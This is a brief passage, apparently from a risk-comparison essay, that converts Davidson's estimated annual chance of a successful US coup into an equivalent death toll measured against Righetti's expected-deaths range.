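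Leaving these differences aside, Davidson's 0.35 per cent annual chance of a successful coup in the United States would be as serious as Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths a year if such a coup were as bad as 4 million deaths. Under Righetti's 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year, that threshold could be anywhere between about 340,000 and 87 million deaths. The calculation also leaves out coups in other countries and attacks by groups and states.
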